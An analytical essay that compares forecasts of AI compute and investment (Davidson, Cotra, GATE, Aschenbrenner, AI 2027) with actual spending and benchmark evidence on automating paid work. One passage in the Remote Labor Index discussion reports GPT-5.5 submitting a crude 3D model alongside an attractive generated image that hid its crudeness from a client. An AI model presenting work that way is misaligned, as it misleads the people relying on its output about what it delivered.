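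Chips take time to install after they are sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. OpenAI's 1.7 million were then 11% or 14% of the running chips, so Epoch estimates its share at 10% to 15%.

The figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending come from documents it showed investors that September, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. That brings the total to $6.8 billion, which most people round to $7 billion.

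Only about a tenth of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training went on the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, computer-generated training data, and models that OpenAI never released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their computing costs when they listed their shares. Final runs took 12% of the $216 million that Z.ai spent on research and training, and 23% of MiniMax's $141 million.

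Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger fraction on final runs, since they can copy what others have found to work. MiniMax fits that pattern, although nearly half of its training cost may come from a single family of video models, and the estimate for those is rough. Z.ai doesn't fit it. With only three companies, one can conclude only that the final run was a minority of the budget at each.

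GPT-4.5's final training run used about 0.35% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2024. This estimate is the product of four shares. OpenAI had about 6% of the world's AI chips, spent 74% of its computing budget on research and training, put 10% of that into final runs, and used about 80% of the final-run money on GPT-4.5. A direct count gives nearly the same answer, because 63,000 chips running for a third of a year is 21,000 chip-years, or 0.3% of what 7 million chips can do in a year.

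These shares can change independently, so capex and the cost of the largest run need not rise together. In 2025 the hyperscalers raised their capex by 69%, while OpenAI trained its flagship model with less computation than the year before. Conversely, a laboratory that moved chips from experiments to a final run could make that run several times larger in a year when capex stayed flat.

### Which laboratories use the chips

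OpenAI probably uses the most computing power of the independent laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Together, the three had fewer than 4 million, or 20% to 30% of the chips then in operation.

Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their frontier laboratories share it with other parts of the business. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. As a first guess, Epoch assumes that each laboratory gets half of its parent's chips, or about 15% of the world total for the two combined. Together, the five laboratories probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest went to smaller developers, people running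 open models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of all chips sold rose from about 6% to between 8% and 9%. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch expected the computing power of both OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold in 2026.

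The two companies can't grow faster than the industry for long. If they start with 20% of the world's chips and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch calculates that for the quadrupling to continue, the industry would have to more than double its capex every year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

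Davidson's similar limit, about 10% of the world's yearly computation, applies to a single run instead of a whole company. In 2025, reaching it in four months would have taken 30% of all suitable chips, more than any laboratory could have used. A four-month run on 30% of OpenAI's chips would have used only about 1% of the world's yearly computation.

### Whether spending was the part they got right

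In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson had come close on willingness to spend and the price of computation but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. His numbers come from John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 with data from Epoch AI. Alexander and Crox report different totals for the yearly growth of effective compute.

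| Yearly growth | Alexander, expected | Alexander, actual | Crox, expected | Crox, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | about 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold | about 2-fold (implied) | 4- to 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | about 1.2-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 2.5-fold | about 12-fold |

Crox's figure of 2.5-fold is for Davidson alone and reflects the settings that the interactive version of the model uses before wake-up. Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold is for Cotra and Davidson together, and it's hard to reproduce from what either of them wrote. In Davidson's summary of Cotra's forecast, spending, price and algorithms each improve at a continuous rate of 28% a year, which combines to 2.3-fold a year. Davidson's own best guesses for the period just after wake-up combine to 4.5-fold. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as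 the actual growth of physical computation alone, so one of his two figures may be a mistake.

The actual figures agree better. Alexander multiplied separate estimates for spending, the price of computation and the length of training runs, while Crox used the low end of Epoch's overall figure for training computation.

The error about algorithms was larger than the error about physical computation under both Alexander's and Crox's baselines. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall with Alexander's figures and a little under three fifths with Crox's. Physical computation accounts for the rest.

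In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defines willingness to spend as the money that companies put into chips and data centres, and he credits the forecasters with more or less predicting the build-out of the past few years. But the forecasts that were roughly right were for the cost of a single training run, not for data-centre construction. Cotra got that cost roughly right for 2024, and Davidson's growth rate for it, 2.1-fold a year, was close to the 2.4-fold that Epoch measured. Davidson separately expected the world's spending on AI chips to grow by about a quarter a year even after wake-up, which was much too low.

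Cotra assumed that spending on training runs would grow rapidly until 2025 and then by a factor of 1.4 a year or less. The slower rate has hardly been tested yet. If training costs keep rising at the pace of the past decade, they will exceed her forecast before the end of the 2020s, even if her figure for 2025 was too high.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She thought progress toward a vaguer goal would be slower and chose a halving time of two to three and a half years. Alexander says later research found that the speed of progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, where they have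 not. Threefold progress a year would halve the computation needed every seven or eight months.

The superforecasters did better than Cotra here. They expected a halving time of 1.6 years, though only for image classification. The dates from her model moved so far back because their estimate of spending was low.

The error about algorithms matters to the question of a wake-up because if the same money buys much more capable AI than Davidson expected, AI can reach his 6% condition earlier without an unusually expensive training run. The cost of the largest run is then a poor indicator of how near the condition is.

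### Which part of the response appeared

Davidson expected spending on the largest training run to grow after wake-up mostly because the run would use a rising share of the world's AI chips, and partly because total spending on chips would grow.

Total spending did grow, and much faster than Davidson predicted. The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Adjusted for the roughly 30% annual improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips, it grew about 2.3-fold in the units Davidson used, compared with the 1.25-fold he expected after wake-up.

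Dividing the cost of the largest run by that year's spending on AI equipment gives an estimate of the share. The lower spending figures below assume that none of the hyperscalers' 2023 capex was for AI, and the higher ones assume that half was. The figure for 2022 is Davidson's estimate of the AI chip market.

| | Largest run | Spending on AI equipment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $40 million | about $20 billion | 0.2% |
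| 2024 | $390 million | $50–100 billion | 0.4–0.8% |
| 2025, if no run cost more than GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $150–200 billion | 0.2–0.3% |
| 2025, if someone paid for a $1 billion run | $1 billion | $150–200 billion | 0.5–0.7% |

Between 2022 and 2024 the ratio grew by a factor of two to four, or 1.4 to 2 a year. Davidson expected a factor of about 1.7 a year before any wake-up. The comparison is loose, because the 2022 market figure leaves out servers and networking and the cost figures for the two runs use different definitions, but it doesn't suggest an acceleration.

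In 2025 the ratio either stopped rising or fell. To double it, as happens after wake-up in Davidson's model, a company would have had to spend $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion on a single run, which is about a fifth to a quarter of what OpenAI spent in total on computing for research and training that year. Even the $1 billion run that Cotra predicted would have left the ratio at about its 2024 level.

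Companies mostly haven't yet made the quick gain that Davidson expected from devoting a rising share of the world's AI computation to a single training run. GPT-4.5 used about 0.3% of a year's computation on the world's AI chips, a thirtieth of his ceiling, and GPT-5 probably used 0.1% or less. In the near term, a laboratory can get only part of the way to the ceiling by moving chips from experiments and inference to training. To reach it, the laboratory would first have to own or rent a much larger share of the world's chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to do.

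## Forecasts of total AI investment and what happened

By 2025 the cost of the largest training run was no longer a good guide to total AI spending. Three well-known projections estimate the total: Epoch AI's GATE model, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* and the scenario *AI 2027*. All three appeared between June 2024 and April 2025, when spending was already climbing.

### How GATE derives investment from expected automation

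In Davidson's model, spending accelerates when AI crosses a threshold that he picked. GATE uses an imaginary planner instead of a threshold. The planner runs the world economy and divides its output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as machinery. It tries to maximize the value of a typical household's lifetime consumption, giving less weight to consumption in the distant future.

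To work out what more hardware is worth, the planner follows its effects through the economy. Hardware and better algorithms together supply effective compute. The planner uses some of it for training, and larger training runs let AI do more of the tasks that people are paid for. In simplified form:

share of tasks automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (OOMs gained ÷ OOMs needed for full automation)

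If AI starts with 10% of tasks and needs five more orders of magnitude to do them all, each order of magnitude automates another 18% of tasks. The planner uses the remaining computation to run "digital workers", which do the automated tasks alongside people. Tasks depend on one another, so the ones AI can't yet do limit output. As output grows, the planner has more to invest.

Adjustment costs stop the planner from buying all the hardware at once. For ordinary capital, *GATE* uses the following formula, and it treats computing hardware in a similar way:

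cost of expansion = *I* + *a* × *I*² ÷ 2*K*

*I* is what the planner adds to the stock in a year, valued at normal prices, and *K* is the existing stock. *a*, measured in years, sets how steeply costs rise. If *a* is one year, adding 20% to the stock costs 10% more than the normal price, and doubling the stock costs 50% more. Tripling it, as the world did with AI chips in 2025, costs twice the normal price.

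Spending in GATE rises because the planner expects automation to pay, a calculation missing from Davidson's model.

### What the planner would have spent in 2025

With GATE's default settings, the planner starts by investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* three months earlier gave slightly lower figures of nearly $20 trillion a year, or 20% of output.

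The five hyperscalers' capex for calendar 2025, including spending unrelated to AI, was about $413 billion. The planner would have spent 60 times as much. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capex of five technology companies already exceeds world investment in oil and gas production.

The planner's figure is so high because full automation would let AI capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. By a rough calculation, a $25 trillion investment would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months.

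Potlogea and Ho tested two possible reasons why real investors spend so much less. One is that a company that pays for research captures only part of the benefit, since rivals also learn from it. When they made the planner undervalue research by a factor of ten, its investment in 2025 barely changed. This may be because the adjustment applies only to research, while hardware keeps its full return.

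The other reason is doubt about how far automation will go. The planner assumed a 50% chance that AI would stall after automating 30% of tasks. Together with the first adjustment, this cut investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. That is still roughly $16 trillion, nearly 40 times the hyperscalers' capex.

Potlogea and Ho also listed explanations they did not model. Investors may fear regulation or punitive taxes on AI profits, or may not know what it will cost to build robots for physical work. They may dislike bets with unknown odds, assume the future will resemble the past, or follow the crowd. Investors may also have noticed something important that GATE leaves out. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause, but took the result as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

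That inference is weak because the same default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The gap is therefore at least as much evidence against the model as against investors. GATE assumes that every task can be automated with enough computation, and that AI without a body can replace people even in manual work. Without the uncertainty adjustment, the planner also knows all this in advance. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI warns that the outputs depend on such assumptions, that they are not its forecasts, and that the quantitative results are unreliable.

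GATE does better on the order of events. Its planner invests heavily before AI produces much value, and capex did far exceed AI revenue in 2024 and 2025. But a speculative boom would look the same at this stage, and GATE can't represent one because it has no interest rates, lenders or competing firms.

The model can't be used to date a wake-up either, because the planner's spending leaps at the start of the simulation instead of accelerating later. The closest it comes is in the version with uncertainty, where the planner learns that AI will not stall at 30% of tasks only once AI has passed that level, and should then invest more. That would be a much later wake-up than Davidson's, which comes at 6% of cognitive tasks.

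### Aschenbrenner's table and the AI 2027 forecast

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extended existing trends to make a rough projection of yearly AI investment: $150 billion in 2024, $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. Stock Alarm's *Situational Awareness, Two Years Later* (2026), a review on an investment website, lists the $8 trillion among the essay's main predictions, along with the arrival by 2027 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

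In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding and then builds superintelligence, all within 2027. Its supplement *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how many chips the world could build and what they would cost.

Dean based his forecast on the supply chain. AI chips need wafers from advanced factories, a packaging process that joins processors to memory, and fast memory that few companies make. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity about 1.6-fold a year, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand. Dean expected packaging and memory production to exceed those figures and double each year. After allowing for chips becoming harder to make, he expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year. He also expected chips to improve 1.35-fold a year,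 so the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold annually.

Dean did not expect wafers to be a constraint before 2028. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant TSMC production lines in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, he expected a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production to about 25% a year. Davidson had assumed that spending on AI computation would grow at that rate from the moment of wake-up. By Dean's estimate, AI chips had taken little factory capacity from other chips by 2023, so their production still had room to grow quickly. This helps explain why spending on them outran Davidson's forecast.

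Dean estimated that AI data centres needed 9 gigawatts of power in 2024 and projected that they would need 15 in 2025, 29 in 2026 and 62 in 2027. His spending figures, which start at $110 billion in 2023, are in the table below. In the scenario itself, the leading company has $18 billion in annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and $55 billion in 2026.

### The forecasts against spending, year by year

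There is no agreed figure for global AI spending, so this section compares the forecasts with several measures. The table below gives the five hyperscalers' total capex and a range for the part that was probably for AI.

Other estimates are meant to cover the whole world. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts suppliers' revenue from AI infrastructure, including chips, storage, networking and security tools, at $337 billion in 2025. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) gives a baseline estimate of $765 billion in 2026 for AI computing equipment, data centres and power, a scope close to what Dean set out to measure.

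Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives the broadest figure, about $1 trillion for 2026. The bank's economists subtracted the hyperscalers' 2022 capex from their capex in later years, then added spending by private companies, other listed companies and firms outside the United States.

The table is in billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner gave no figures for 2025 or 2027, so those entries are estimates based on steady growth between the years he did give.

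| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecasts** | | | | |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 150 | about 270 | 500 | about 1,000 |
| GATE default run (Potlogea and Ho) | | 25,000 | | |
| Dean, April 2025 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| **Spending** | | | | |
| Five hyperscalers, all capex | 226–241 | 381–416 | 785–805 (guidance) | about 1,100 (analysts' forecast) |
| Part of it probably for AI | 76–151 | 231–305 | 635–730 | |
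| Worldwide AI equipment (S&P Global) | | 337 | | |
| Worldwide AI data centres and power (Goldman Sachs) | | | 765 | 1,011 |
| All AI investment worldwide (Goldman Sachs) | | | about 1,000 | |

Dean's figure for 2024 looks too high. It exceeds everything the five hyperscalers spent that year on all their businesses, and xAI and the neoclouds would add only about $17 billion. Part of the excess may arise because Dean prices chips by "total cost of ownership", which usually includes running costs as well as the purchase price. Even so, his 5 million chips at $40,000 each come to $200 billion, not $270 billion.

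The evidence for 2025 isn't precise enough to choose between Aschenbrenner's and Dean's forecasts. The low estimate for the hyperscalers is $231 billion. The high estimate is total spending of about $500 billion, which S&P's $337 billion implies if equipment makes up two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. Both forecasts fall inside that range.

Aschenbrenner's and Dean's forecasts of total AI investment for 2026 were both too low, even though both writers expected AGI or superintelligence within about three years. Spending will probably be 1.3 to 2 times Aschenbrenner's figure, and between slightly above and two thirds above Dean's.

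Dean also used an estimate from the research firm Omdia that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta spent $100 billion on AI servers in 2024. That figure excludes buildings and is still 44% of the capex Dean gives for the four companies, which suggests that the higher estimates of AI's share of hyperscaler capex are closer to the truth.

### How AI 2027 scored on its own test

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It scored each quantitative prediction by how fast events moved relative to the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast. Its main result was that events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

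That number is a poor guide to investment, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computation and the AI Futures Project averaged within each category first so that these would not dominate. When it averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. It judged that computation was growing mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training run. Its best guess was that no company had yet done a training run larger than GPT-4.5's.

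The table compares some of the forecasts of money and computation with the estimates of what happened. The figure for the leading company's chips comes from applying Dean's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year to his estimate that OpenAI had 460,000 chips at the end of 2024.

| End of 2025 | AI 2027 and its supplement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | about 20 million |
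| Growth in that stock during the year | 2.1-fold | about 3-fold |
| Leading company's chips | about 1.6 million | about 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| xAI's spending in 2025 | $30 billion | $12.7 billion |

The chip forecasts were good. The world had about 7 million chips at the end of 2024, fewer than the 8.5 million Dean expected, but the stock then grew faster than he forecast. Epoch AI also estimates that 2.7 times as much computing power was installed in 2025 as in 2024, compared with Dean's forecast of 2.2 times.

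Revenue slightly exceeded the forecast in the AI 2027 scenario. That forecast was closer than those in a survey on AI in 2025, whose respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Valuations rose more slowly than the scenario predicted. OpenAI took about six months after the scenario's publication to reach a value that OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, reached in two. Later in 2026, the scenario's authors thought revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast and valuations had roughly caught up.

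The largest error in the table is for xAI, and it arose because Dean took the $30 billion from the company's own announcement. The capex figure would exclude any chips that xAI rented, but the gap is wide.

### Forecasts made after the boom began

Dean made his 2025 estimates for the big companies in much the same way, starting from the budgets they had announced for the year: $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Google and $65 billion at Meta. These total $320 billion, and the four companies spent about $378 billion in calendar 2025. A forecast like this mostly tests whether companies keep to their budgets, so even an accurate one is weak evidence for any theory of AI progress.

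Dean's spending forecast needed little theory. The five hyperscalers' capex grew by 51% in 2024, and in early 2025 someone who knew nothing about AI could have assumed the same rate for 2025 and 2026. Dean's forecast was close to that, at 48% and then 50%. Actual growth was faster in both years, at around 70% in 2025 and probably 80% to 90% in 2026.

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 is a stronger test. Capex had been flat in 2023, and growth for 2024 was only partly visible in company guidance when he published the forecast. He projected that AI investment would more than triple in two years. The hyperscalers' AI spending probably grew five- to eightfold, so he was right about the direction but underestimated the size. His figure for 2024 deserves less credit because nearly half the year had already passed.

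Davidson wrote before the boom, and his forecast of total AI investment was far too low. If the AI chip market had grown at his post-wake-up rate from 2022, it would have reached only about $40 billion in 2025. The hyperscalers alone probably spent roughly four to five times that on AI equipment.

GATE also appeared during the boom, but its planner's $25 trillion is derived from the value of automation, not from recent capex. That figure is therefore a more independent test of a theory than Dean's forecast, and it was about 60 times too high. The forecasts closest to the actual totals relied on company budgets, suppliers' plans and recent trends.

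### What a match in spending confirms

How much a correct forecast supports a theory depends on whether other theories predicted the same thing:

odds after seeing the spending = odds before × (chance of that spending if the theory is right ÷ chance of it if the theory is wrong)

If *AI 2027* is right, the leading companies need vast amounts of hardware by 2027, so high spending in 2025 was almost certain. But anyone who extended the 2024 trend also expected high spending. The spending was therefore only slightly more likely if *AI 2027* is right than if it is wrong, so it barely raises the odds that *AI 2027* is right.

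Dean describes his estimates of chip production and of who gets the chips as relatively independent of the scenario. The sections on how a company uses its chips, and on its costs and revenue, depend much more on the rapid progress that the scenario assumes. Accurate chip numbers therefore support his reading of the supply chain but provide little evidence about whether AI will automate research in 2027.

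Hardware has not yet held back the scenario in *AI 2027*. If companies had cut their capital spending in 2025, the scenario would have become less plausible however quickly AI improved. Its next hardware requirement is also within the companies' plans. Dean expected the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for that year is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

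The scenario was less accurate about what the hardware would achieve. AI Futures Project judged that AI was speeding up AI research by less than predicted. Its estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was similar to its original assumption for the start of the year, mostly because it had decided that the original figure was too high. The scenario also predicted a top score of 85% for mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

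*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it rated as clearly wrong was that open-source models would fade.

Spending in 2027 will not show which view is right either, because people who expect AGI within a year or so and analysts who expect ordinary returns forecast nearly the same amount. Dean forecasts $1 trillion, and Aschenbrenner's table implies the same figure. Goldman Sachs's baseline is $1.01 trillion for data centres and power, and the analysts' consensus that Vanguard compiled is about $1.1 trillion for the hyperscalers.

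The forecasts diverge in 2028. Aschenbrenner projects that investment will double to $2 trillion that year and reach $8 trillion in 2030. Goldman Sachs' baseline rises to $1.2 trillion in 2028 and $1.6 trillion in 2030, and the consensus forecast for the hyperscalers is about $1.2 trillion in both years.

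## The case that the boom is an early wake-up

The argument that the boom is a wake-up depends on three claims. The first is that AI spending rose above its previous trend. The second is that it rose because the people who control the money came to expect AI to take over a large share of paid work. The third is that this change in expectations is the event that takeoff models describe.

The strict version of the argument also requires AI to have met Davidson's 6% condition by 2024, about 12 years sooner than in his median simulation. A looser version drops that requirement and holds that investors saw where AI was heading and began to build before it met the condition. They were therefore early relative to AI's abilities as well as the forecasts. This version fits the evidence much better, but it departs from Davidson's model, in which investors can't respond until AI meets the condition.

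### How far spending rose

Davidson expected world spending on AI computation to grow by a factor of 1.26 a year after wake-up, or 1.6 over two years. The table compares this with the growth in hyperscalers' capital spending.

| | Growth from 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Davidson's path without a wake-up | 1.5-fold |
| Davidson's path after wake-up | 1.6-fold |
| The fastest growth that would not have surprised him (a continuous rate of 40%, or 1.49-fold a year) | 2.2-fold |
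| Five hyperscalers, all capex | 2.5-fold |
| The AI part of that capex, if half of the 2023 total was for AI | about 4-fold |

Spending clearly rose above both of Davidson's paths, one with a wake-up and one without, even allowing for a flat 2023 that makes the growth rate look higher. The two paths are almost the same because he expected chip factories to limit spending whether or not investors had woken up. Growth of 2.5-fold therefore shows that he misjudged that limit, but it doesn't fit the wake-up path any better than the other.

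AI chip production probably grew by taking factory capacity from other products. When Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025, he did not change its growth rate for world chip spending because the boom had not yet led to a meaningful increase in semiconductor production. Buyers still have to pay for the capacity taken from other products, so the spending counts as a response, though not quite the one Davidson modelled. He expected a sharper rise in the share of the world's chips used for a single training run, which had not happened by the end of 2025.

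### What AI could do by 2025

Davidson's condition amounts to about $3 trillion a year of potential output. He thinks the conversion behind that figure is a little high, because many of these tasks include some physical work, but he also expects AI to produce more than the people it replaces.

His simplified growth model gives larger numbers. If people did all the work in the economy and AI automated a share *x* of it, output would grow by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*), and by up to the cube of that factor with unlimited copies of the AI. Automating 6% would raise output by 6% to 20%, or $6 trillion to $20 trillion a year, so $3 trillion is a cautious figure for what the condition requires.

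AI companies earned far less than that. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, less than 1% of $3 trillion. Revenue can be far below the value of the work AI could do, because customers pay less than the work is worth to them and most firms take time to reorganise. But the second reason can explain only part of the gap, because Davidson's definition allows a firm only a year to make the changes. If $3 trillion of work had been ready for automation in early 2025, at least the keenest firms should have been replacing a noticeable amount of labour by 2026.

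The labour market shows only faint signs of this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, found that large-scale job losses had not appeared in overall employment data. A third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce over the coming year, and almost half expected little or no change. In nearly every business function, employers expected larger cuts than they had already made. The clearest change was among software developers aged 22 to 25, whose employment had fallen nearly 20% since 2024.

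Crox estimated that late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research and development, with a central estimate of 2.5%. He relied on interviews with people in the field and on tests in which AI matched researchers given between half an hour and four hours to work. As a check, he reasoned that if AI could automate 1% of the work, a researcher earning $500,000 a year might pay about $500 a month for it, though he thought they would probably pay more. He conceded that the numbers are hard to ground in data.

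AI research is also easier to automate than most work. In Davidson's example, AI that can readily automate 20% of tasks in the general economy may already have automated 40% of those in research and development. If the same two-to-one ratio holds at lower levels, Crox's range becomes 0.5% to 5% of all cognitive tasks, with a central figure just above 1%. Even 5% would not meet the condition.

### Two direct measures that disagree

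A more direct method is to give AI real paid work and see how often a client would accept the result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. The work included architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals an average of 29 hours, with a median of 11.5, and the average price was $633.

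Each AI agent received the client's brief and the input files. Human judges compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges assessed each deliverable as a whole because detailed scoring rubrics had proved inadequate. A design can meet every listed requirement and still look amateurish. The judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

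OpenAI's GDPval, another 2025 benchmark, seems to point the other way. Mazeika and colleagues say it shows AI performing nearly as well as humans on some kinds of tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. They take this as evidence that AI can help people with their work, but not that it can complete a project alone.

Davidson's condition falls between what these two benchmarks measure. He counts tasks, as GDPval does, and an agent that fails a project may still be able to do many of the tasks in it. But he also requires AI to replace the person doing the task, which is closer to what the Remote Labor Index tests. A worker who has to write the instructions, supply the right files and correct the output is still doing part of the job.

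The choice of projects probably makes the 2.5% too low as an estimate for the whole economy. The index excludes back-end programming because its results are hard to judge on a web page, and it gives a lot of weight to design and audiovisual work. Many earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, where AI was already fairly strong. But the index also excludes work that involves talking to clients, and leaving that out would tend to make the index too easy.

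In a review for Epoch AI, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined both benchmarks and a third, APEX-Agents. They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI could automate an entire profession. AI therefore probably fell short of the 6% condition in 2024 and 2025, with GDPval the main reason for doubt.

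### Whether AI met the condition in 2026

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose quickly in 2026. The July result below comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the benchmark's ranking. The last column divides 6% by the score. This gives the share of all cognitive pay that would have to go to work like the benchmark's for AI to reach 6% through that work alone.

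| Date | Best model | Projects completed | Share of cognitive pay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | | 2.5% | more than 100% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 15% |

At the 2025 score, AI could not have met the condition even if all cognitive work resembled these projects. At the November score, it could have met it if such projects made up about a seventh of cognitive work by value. That seems plausible, since so much office work consists of producing files on a computer. But only one model reached this level. The next best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3% of the projects, and at that rate such projects would need to make up 28% of cognitive work by value.

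Part of the increase comes from a better test setup. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A separate AI critic sent poor work back for revision. The 2025 models might have scored above 2.5% with the same help. Davidson's definition would count that higher score, because it allows firms a year of engineering.

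Short, cheap jobs don't seem to have inflated the scores. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, whereas in programming tests longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Automation must also be profitable, which depends on more than the success rate. In the July tests, the spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, compared with the $633 that people charged on average. With the same limit and the November success rate, the cost falls to about $360. Both figures are upper limits for the computing cost, since many projects finish under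 budget and a firm would learn which ones to give to AI.

However, they leave out the cost of checking the work, and AI can't yet check it reliably. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of the work from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. A client would have had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude.

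Davidson's definition also requires enough chips to do all the work. As a very rough estimate, $3 trillion of work at $633 per project is 4.7 billion projects, and at $50 to $150 of computing per project, they would cost $240 billion to $710 billion a year to run. The world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would rent for about $350 billion a year at $2 an hour. The work could therefore have needed between two thirds and twice the number of chips that existed, and companies were already using those chips for other things. By this estimate, a shortage of computation for running AI could have delayed automation in 2025, although Davidson found that this rarely happens in his simulations. The stock of chips has grown since then.

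*Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a Snorkel AI benchmark of 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, gives a similar picture of AI's abilities in 2026. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of the tasks, and several others pass more than 40%. The tasks have verifiable outcomes, which makes them tidier than much real work, so a pass rate near half does not mean that AI could do half of these jobs. Even so, AI may well have met the 6% condition in the second half of 2026, though there is much less reason to think it had done so when the boom began.

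### Why companies spent

If AI had not met the condition, the case for a wake-up depends on what the people spending the money expected. The hyperscalers' disclosures mostly point to demand from customers. Wachter and Wachter used them to estimate spending in 2027:

- Amazon had commitments from OpenAI for 2 gigawatts and from Anthropic for 5 gigawatts of capacity on its Trainium chips.
- Alphabet had contracts to supply several gigawatts of its own AI chips, with most of the revenue due in 2027.
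- Microsoft had signed leases that had not yet started, and their value rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.
- Oracle had raised its revenue forecast for its 2027 fiscal year to $90 billion, up from $67 billion the year before.

Meta's case is different, as its stated plans tie further investment to its own Superintelligence Labs.

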